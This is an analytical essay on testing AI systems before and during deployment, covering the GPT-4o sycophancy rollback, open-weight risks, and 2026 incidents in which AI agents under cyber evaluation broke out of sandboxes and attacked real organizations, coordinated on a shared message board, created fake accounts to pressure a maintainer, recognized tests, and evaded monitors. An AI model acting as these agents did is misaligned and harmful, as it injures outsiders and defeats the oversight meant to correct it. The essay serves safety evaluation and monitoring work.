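A company cannot easily set a filter correctly in the laboratory because it does not know how common attacks will be. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter stops 99% of attacks but also 1% of ordinary conversations. It will stop about 100 ordinary conversations for every attack it stops. If attacks are ten times as common, the ratio falls to about ten to one, and the same setting may be acceptable. Testing the filter on stored conversations can give a rough estimate of the false alarm rate, but a new model attracts new kinds of work, and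 the filter will wrongly flag some of it.

It is safer to start with a strict filter and loosen it later than to start with a loose one and tighten it, because a filter that is too strict annoys users, while one that is too loose may help an attacker. The decision to release the model relied on the original filter, so the company should repeat the jailbreak tests each time it loosens the filter.

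### The GPT-4o rollback

Tone can also need checking before live use, though it seems the easiest property to leave until then. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed this. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries tried to provoke bad behavior from the original GPT-4o before its launch in 2024.

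On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in two posts over the following week.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, and each had looked useful on its own. One change was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

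The update did well on the standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it effectively measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also used to train the model in part. A flattering model would do well in both training and the trial, so the trial was unlikely to reveal the flattery. The testers' vague impression was the only evidence that did not depend on whether users felt pleased.

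By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time, so a fault lasting a few days reached many people.

OpenAI then decided that problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability could block a launch, even when its test results are good and the concern is based on testers' impressions. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let users who want to give feedback try models early. A company can still adjust some behavior after release, such as how warmly the model greets people, but it should check before release whether the model praises someone's plan to stop taking their medication.

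### Vague thresholds and careless rivals

The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework commits OpenAI to little because it does not state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. This criticism applies to the central requirement, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A safeguard that stops 90% of attackers and one that stops 99.9% might both pass, depending on who is judging.

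Anthropic replies to this kind of criticism that nobody can yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will be enough. That is probably true, and a precise but wrong number could be worse than a careful argument. But the company then decides whether its own argument is good enough. Its policy requires an outside review when a model can automate AI research and the public version of the risk report leaves out information that an outside expert would need. It also requires one when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it, though that review may stay private.

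A second criticism is that companies can lower their standards in response to rivals. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts, admit the change publicly, and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase. Its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one careful company paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development.

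This argument has some merit for misuse. If an attacker can already get the same help from an unprotected model, blocking it in a second model prevents little harm. The argument is much weaker for harm a model might cause by itself. A rival's unsafe agent does not make a company's own agent less likely to delete customers' files, so relaxing the safeguards against such deletions adds as much risk as it would if the rival had no agent.

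thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticizes Anthropic for breaking earlier promises on which many people had based important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from a research group on AI governance, fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, it prefers honesty about a company's limits to promises that the company would not keep.

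Anthropic has since held models back without waiting for its rivals. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Its chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. The pause is better evidence of Anthropic's caution than its policy is, but the company can also end it at any time.

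### Open weights

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within a day because the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. When a company publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, anyone can download and run the model, so the company can no longer withdraw it. For this reason, OpenAI could not reverse any step in the release of GPT-2, even though it took the steps slowly.

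Publishing the weights also removes most of the safeguards. The company can no longer block accounts or filter conversations, and users can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. The test before release therefore has to measure what the model can do after hostile users retrain it.

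Under OpenAI's framework, testers do that retraining themselves if the company plans to release the weights, as they did for its gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI had already delayed the models for more safety tests, explaining that weights cannot be pulled back once released. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and found that it still did not reach the High level. OpenAI also argued that the model added little to what other open models could already do.

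A model should be further below the danger level before its developer publishes the weights than before the developer offers it only on its own computers. If someone finds a new way to get dangerous help from a model on OpenAI's computers, the company can add a filter or withdraw the model, but it can't do either with a downloaded copy. OpenAI's test used the training methods available in 2025, and people can apply better methods to the same file years later. The FDA similarly advises a wider safety margin when a drug's harm is irreversible. Publishing the weights does let outside researchers study a model closely and prevents any company from taking it away from those who rely on it. For a weak model, these advantages probably outweigh the risk.

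## What must be verified before an AI agent is tested with real tools or internet access?

An AI agent is a language model paired with software that carries out the commands the model writes, often for hours at a time. A command to open a database looks much the same whether the database belongs to an invented company in an exercise or to a real one. The network setup determines which one the agent reaches, so a wrong setting can let an agent out of a lab test without anyone noticing.

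In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute each found that models under test had acted against real people or organizations. All three had been measuring how well the models could hack, partly to learn whether the models had crossed a capability threshold. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because filters would hide what the models could do. That left the sandbox as the main protection for everyone outside the test.

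### An offline test that was online

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The company began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. It found that a model had broken into real organizations' systems in six runs, which made up three incidents.

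All six were "capture the flag" exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. In these exercises, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look.

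In four of the runs, the model Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with a matching web address. It obtained passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The software stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. The model used information from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application.

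Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A lack of outside complaints is therefore poor evidence that a test has stayed inside its sandbox.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer who watched 3,000 runs for trouble would have an 88% chance of seeing none. The rate varied widely between exercises, and four of the six runs came from one of them. Still, the average suggests that watching the agents is a slow way to find an open connection. Testing every route to the internet before the first run would have been much more likely to reveal the open connection in this case.

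### How the models responded to signs that their targets were real

Anthropic published a first explanation in July and a longer analysis in September. For the September analysis, its researchers restarted the models from various points in the original runs, sometimes after changing the evidence given to the models.

| Model | In the original run | When researchers reran it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Recognized in all four runs that the company was real, but continued | Attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorized the attack |
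| Mythos 5 | Noted that the upload would be wrong on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation | Continued when the signs of reality were clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous |
| Research model | Treated its targets as simulated for most of the run, then realized that one was real and stopped | Continued the attack in most reruns |

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend). The models had been told they were offline, so they arguably had reason to think everything they reached was part of the exercise. Anthropic also cautiously noted that the newest of the three models had behaved best.

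By September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. Mythos 5 had cited the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. When researchers showed separate copies of the model single results from the run, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic now blames recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring now, because the reruns suggest it may have been luck.

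Anthropic had meanwhile found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, which is useful because most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models were involved.

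The new explanation changes what a developer has to check. Accurate instructions and a closed connection would be enough if the models had only been misinformed, but if they tend to explain away the evidence, evaluators cannot rely on them to notice a mistake in the set-up.

Even an unbiased model could not always tell whether it was in a simulation. If one exercise in 1,000 is online by mistake, and the model sees something that is 100 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation, the chance that its target is real is still only about 9%. The model would be right to think it was probably in a simulation, but wrong to continue, because a test score does not justify a 9% chance of breaking into a real company. An agent therefore has to stop whenever it is unsure whether its target is real.

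### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox that was meant to be closed. They needed to install software during their tasks, so OpenAI had given them access to an internal service that could fetch it from the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they were mainly looking for solutions to a hacking test called ExploitGym. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, because they thought it might have those solutions.

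The agents were supposed to work separately, but they also used the software service as a message board to share passwords and discoveries. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO", which the first treated as permission. Some agents that found the board refused to take part.

The technical report from OpenAI shows how many chances the company had to stop this.

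| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call responders advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the software service. They take it offline and begin repairs |
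| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and build a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |

On 5 July the staff treated the problem as a fault in the software service and repaired it. That would have been reasonable for an ordinary bug, but these agents were searching for flaws and found new ones a day after the evaluations resumed. The leaders handling the response had not understood the significance of the message board, although another team had seen an agent using it in May.

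OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is probably true, but the company improved its monitors using what it knew about this incident, so they may work less well on the next one. A faster alert might also have changed little by itself, since somebody received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. Drug trials have written stopping rules for this reason. An agent test could have a similar rule that ends the evaluation after any unauthorized exit and doesn't let it restart until somebody has explained both how and why the agents left.

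### What to check before each evaluation

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out practices for outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Anthropic says it follows these practices itself.

By default, such a test should run in a sandbox with no internet access, whose only outside connection is to the model itself. Evaluators should verify this before every evaluation, because Anthropic and Irregular both missed the open connection for months. A single check at setup would not catch a setting that someone else changes later.

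The isolation OpenAI has required since August must also hold if one part fails. An agent that takes over one workload or supporting service must not gain access to the internet or other internal networks through that alone. This would have helped in July, when only one service separated the agents from the internet. OpenAI applies its strictest controls to Astra and to all hacking-related work.

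Anthropic also wants evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the test. The model first studies the configuration, then tries to escape, and must stop and report if it gets out. During this exercise, people watch it closely, and it has no internet access and ideally a second sandbox around the first. An ordinary check can find a connection that somebody left open, but it may miss a flaw that only a very capable attacker would discover. It makes sense to use the model that will take the test, since a weaker one might miss the same flaw.

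A few failed escape attempts are not enough to show that a sandbox is secure. If one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, 100 attempts have only about a 10% chance of revealing the flaw, but a model would almost certainly escape at least once in an evaluation with 5,000 equally determined runs. Anthropic therefore recommends probing at length. Human experts still need to examine the sandbox, because a model that deliberately made a poor attempt would give false reassurance.

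Evaluators should confirm that every task has a solution, because an agent that cannot solve a task by the intended route may look for another. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the July message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

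This requirement is difficult to meet when testing whether a model can find unknown flaws, since nobody may know whether there is one to find. Removing every unsolved task would also remove those that could reveal a new ability. It might be better to let the agent declare a task impossible, end the run there, and give it credit when it is right. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognizing broken tasks and stopping safely. The January incident, in which the model tried to abort and could not, suggests that the agent's means of ending a run also has to work.

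The agent also needs to recognize when it has finished. Most of the agents on OpenAI's message board already had the answer they needed but expected the scoring software to check how they had found it. The software didn't, so their further attacks on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

The easiest of Anthropic's practices to adopt is phrasing limits as instructions. If somebody has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the model a reason to treat every real system it finds as fake. The instructions should also list the permitted targets and actions.

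Instructions alone would not have been enough to keep Mythos 5 within its limits. Anthropic has since built simulated exercises modeled on the incidents, including one that can only be solved by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 was the model most willing to do so, and in the re-created capture-the-flag exercise it was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time.

### How quickly a monitor has to act

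Anthropic's last requirement is a monitor that is given the limits of the exercise, checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that breaks those limits. Before July, the company had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. The monitor it has since built for its own evaluations blocks a suspicious action before the computer carries it out, then ends the task and alerts a person.

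OpenAI requires monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the rule covers all use with tools. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

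Up to an hour could therefore pass before anyone stops the agent. That would have been fast enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which took several days. But the malicious software that Mythos 5 uploaded was online for only about an hour, and 15 systems installed it in that time. For actions that can do immediate harm, the monitor needs to block the action before people investigate. OpenAI is working toward automatic shutdown for severe cases.

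OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model itself uses, though this varies a lot. At that rate, an evaluation that needed $100,000 of computing would cost about $120,000 with monitoring, which is probably much less than investigating a breach would cost.

Anthropic tested several monitors on the three main incidents and found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor should therefore get information about the network directly from the network, and judge the agent's actions without relying on the agent's explanation of them.

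Developers can test a monitor much as they would test a safety driver, by staging escape attempts in a sealed environment without warning the staff on duty. They can then count how many attempts the monitor and the staff stop in time. The drill would also show whether the staff are willing to end an expensive run.

### When the connection is deliberate

The sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, worked as designed, but the design included internet access, which was then standard in AISI's hacking tests. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unexpected data leaving a test system.

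The institute reviewed 122 runs of one exercise by several models. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that agents in ten of these runs took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), which means they occurred in one of the other models' 79 runs.

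In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no evidence that any of the actions caused harm. In August, the institute acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled the behavior. It has since stopped giving models internet access by default.

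The sandbox was intentionally left open, so checking whether it was sealed would not have prevented this. When a test has an open connection, people outside the test depend on the model not to harm them and on whatever can stop the model if it starts to.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

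These cases are still informative because submitting a form is a normal thing for an agent to do. A monitor that looks only for hacking would probably let the submission through. Evaluators would have to decide beforehand which forms an agent may submit, and either block the rest or require a person's approval.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. It is unclear whether the company has restored that access. By the end of August, it had restarted its internal and external hacking evaluations, but under practices that keep them offline by default. Under Anthropic's August terms, if an outside evaluator needs the internet to test an unreleased model, the company and the evaluator should first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that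 goes beyond its declared scope. The same condition would be sensible for internal tests.

OpenAI's rules are stricter for high-risk work. OpenAI bars those workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another system, according to its technical report. The only exception is a service that supplies stored web content to tasks that need it. Other research can use this service, sometimes with live pages, if OpenAI approves it.

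### Realism or containment

Evaluators connected agents to the internet to make tests more realistic. Websites change, log-in pages fail, and other people's software returns unexpected results, so an agent that does well on stored pages may do badly on live ones. A sealed test also cannot show how an agent treats people outside the test. In July, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to weigh this realism against the risk.

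Models may also behave differently when they think a test is artificial. In the re-created exercises, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being evaluated. Running more sealed tests may not settle that disagreement.

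As evaluators make their replicas of the internet more convincing, models will have more reason to mistake the real internet for a replica. The research model in Anthropic's third incident spent a long time checking whether its internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica.

Still, developers can avoid much of this conflict by separating two kinds of test. They need to turn a model's safeguards off to measure how well it can hack, but they can run that test on copies of real software in a sealed environment, because attacking a stranger's server would add little to the result. They can leave the safeguards on when they measure how well an agent books travel or orders supplies, which will eventually require real websites. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside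 infrastructure in a hacking test.

Testing whether a model without safeguards would deceive or attack real people would be difficult to justify if those people had not agreed to take part. Evaluators could instead create a software project and pay programmers to maintain it, after telling them that some contributors might be AI agents trying to manipulate them. The test would include real human responses, and everyone exposed would have consented. It would cost more than using an open internet connection and cover fewer situations, but it would give evidence about the behavior AISI saw.

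### Whether the model itself has to show restraint

In its October account of the incident, AISI (2026) says evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. This seems right for a lab test, because developers run the test to find out what the model will do, so they can't require proof of good behavior first. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

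OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents still got out. A model needs a stronger sandbox if it is more capable or tries harder to leave, so evidence that the model shows restraint is useful even when the test is sealed.

A rough estimate of expected harm can compare the benefit of a better monitor with that of a better-behaved model. If developers run 1,000 exercises as tempting as the one Anthropic re-created, and a monitor stops 99% of harmful actions, a model that attempts one in 80% of runs would succeed eight times on average. A model that attempts one in 30% of runs would succeed three times. A monitor that stopped 99.9% would reduce the eight to 0.8, so in this example, cutting the monitor's misses to a tenth helps more than switching to the better-behaved model. Most exercises are much less tempting, and the calculation assumes that the monitor works equally well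 on both models. That assumption may be wrong, since Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

When developers deliberately connect a model to real tools or the internet, they can no longer rely on isolation, so they need evidence that the model respects limits. The model's own answers are not enough evidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated versions of the AISI exercise, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

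Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. Good behavior in a simulation is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognized the test. A simulated test can therefore give developers good reason to refuse a model live access, but passing it does not show that live access is safe. An agent in wide use might face thousands of similar temptations, so even a rare lapse would matter.

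Developers can allow for the remaining doubt by limiting what the agent can do at first. A reasonable first live trial might give one agent a single account on a website whose owner has agreed to the test, with the normal safeguards on and a person approving everything the agent submits.

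## Which failures appear only in the field, and how should testing allow for them?

Even a trial with one agent, one account and a person approving every submission can fail in a way that nobody thought to check. This is the best argument against long lists of preconditions. Developers cannot find every failure beforehand, so a rule that no serious failure may remain would prevent an honest developer from ever starting the live test.

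Lengthening the list may help less than expected. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has 100 undiscovered faults, each causing a failure once in 10,000 hours on average. The system then fails about once every 100 hours. A 1,000-hour test would reveal nine or ten of the faults. If engineers fixed these and added a check for each to their list, the system would still fail about once every 110 hours. The test would help far more if a single common fault caused most of the failures, but developers have probably removed most of the common faults by the time a system is nearly ready for live testing.

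### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When a limited number of staff used it under monitoring, the model took unwanted actions that the company's existing evaluations had not revealed.

Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around the restriction. In one case it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only inside the company. In another it got past a security scanner that had blocked its first attempt. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so controls that judged one action at a time gave little protection.

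OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions and made the model's actions easier for users to inspect. It also built a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it and alert the user.

To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI put the model back into a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

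This seems enough evidence for a return to limited use, but not for much more. If OpenAI had replayed 20 situations without a serious miss, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 14%. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on a machine. It did no damage, but only because it happened to time out.

OpenAI also already knew about the situations it replayed, so a stricter test would keep some incidents from the monitor's designers until the monitor was finished. The quiet weeks after the restart are reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI can spot trouble. On the day it published this account, it was still connecting agents from a hacking evaluation to the break-in at Hugging Face a week earlier.

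### Waymo and the school buses

In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

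Most of the 2025 dates below come from Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the new software, which reaches the fleet broadly in mid-September |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
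| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car in Austin passes a school bus that is picking up children |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November 2025, and of no collisions.

The immediate cause in the January case was different: a remote assistant's wrong answer. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and asked an assistant in Michigan whether it was looking at a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

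NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is hidden and that an inquiry is not a finding.

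The fix may have made incidents less frequent even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months. If NHTSA counted incidents through the following nine months or so of school, most would fall after the fix even if the monthly rate had dropped by three-quarters. But the fix clearly didn't end the problem, although Waymo had validated it before installing it. The same could happen to OpenAI's safeguards, because a test based on past incidents provides little evidence about how they would handle a similar failure with another cause.

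It is debatable whether this failure could have appeared only in the field. School buses are a familiar hazard, and an engineer could have parked one on a closed course to test whether the car stayed stopped. Shadow mode might also have revealed the failure, but supervised mileage probably would not have. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in the fall of 2025, so the 12 citations came over roughly 14 million miles. At that rate, a car driving California's minimum of 50,000 miles would have about a 4% chance of getting a citation. Even if Waymo's cars illegally passed ten buses for every citation, the chance of passing at least one in 50,000 miles would be only about a third.

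### Why earlier tests miss such failures

Simulators don't capture everything that happens on the road. In the panel discussion covered by the Reason Foundation, Chris Urmson, the head of Aurora, said developers record real traffic, replay it in simulators with the difficult parts exaggerated, and then check the results on the road. Chris Gerdes of Stanford added that without road tests, developers won't know how wrong their simulators are. A simulation could have predicted the January case in Austin only if someone had programmed it to include a remote assistant who misjudged the scene.

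Short tests miss what happens in long tasks. If an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance, at each step, of trying to get around a restriction, a 20-step test would reveal this about 2% of the time, but an agent on a 2,000-step task would try it at least once about 86% of the time. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task continued, so the risk may also grow. The company's long-running model took an hour to get out of its sandbox, so a 30-minute evaluation would have missed the escape.

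Some faults appear only when several conditions occur together. Twenty conditions that are each either present or absent, such as rain, darkness or a stopped bus, can combine in more than a million ways. Eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover every pair of conditions in all four combinations of present and absent, but they can easily miss a fault that needs five or six conditions together. Waymo's fault needed a stopped school bus, the older feature for priority vehicles, the new prediction method, and a calculation that the car was in the way.

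### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a car, a language model may behave more carefully because it is being tested. By late 2026, researchers had several measurements of how often models consider whether they are being tested.

AISI reported the highest figure on 2 December. In 96% of runs of one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider this question without acting on the answer, so the figure alone doesn't show that the test result was misleading.

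Anthropic tried to measure how test awareness affected the model's choices, using tools that read its internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, these tools linked a particular choice to the model's belief that it was being tested, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a reader who wants to correct the audit for test awareness needs to know which way to adjust the results.

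Two other studies at first seem to disagree about the direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

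*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety evaluations and in similar real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but models did much better when correctly told what the evaluation measured and much worse when told the wrong purpose.

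The sentence in peralice's experiment also revealed roughly what the benchmark measured, so the results may be compatible. A model may behave better in a test than in the field if it correctly guesses the test's purpose, and worse if it guesses wrongly. Developers therefore can't correct every test score by the same amount. They have to compare test behavior with behavior in real use, as OpenAI is starting to do, which means some real use has to come first.

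Chinese models have the problem too. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that their awareness of tests rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

### Preparing for unknown failures

A developer that expects failures it cannot name must still prepare for them. It can check beforehand that its staff will notice a failure, stop the system, undo the damage, and keep the system small enough that any damage done before they stop it is tolerable. An honest developer can pass a gate that requires these four abilities.

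A simple formula shows how they work together:

failures before the system stops = failures needed to notice + failures per day × days from noticing to stopping

Suppose a new fault causes two failures a day across a whole fleet, and staff need to see three failures before they recognize a pattern. The 56 days in the first two rows run from Waymo's first known school-bus case to the end of its repair program. The other figures are invented.

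| Cars with the new software | Days from noticing to stopping | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56 | 3 + 112 = 115 |
| One in ten | 56 | 3 + 11 = 14 |
| All | 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| One in ten | 2 | 3 + 0.4 = 3.4 |

With a tenth of the fleet, staff need about 15 days to see three failures instead of a day and a half, but they still need to see three. Limiting exposure helps because fewer failures follow those three. In this example, stopping quickly helps even more, which is a good reason to rehearse it.

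The ability to notice failures is the one most likely to get worse as models improve. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, researchers told models to escape while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions, and 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. A developer should therefore retest its monitor with each new model.

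It also helps if somebody outside the company can notice failures. The school bus in the January case had cameras that record cars passing its stop arm, so the evidence did not depend on Waymo. AI agents on private computers usually work without this kind of outside monitoring.

Whether a paused session stays stopped depends on who makes the decision. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a session, the user reviews the alert and may let the model continue. This is convenient for false alarms, but the user also wants the task finished. For serious alerts, it would be safer to have someone else decide.

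Attempts to undo an AI system's action can fail even when staff act quickly. OpenAI soon withdrew results that its model had published, which described a better way to train a small language model. But others competing at the same task had already seen the method, and six later record entries credited it, including one from an Anthropic model. Nobody was hurt, but a customer's private file could have spread in the same way.

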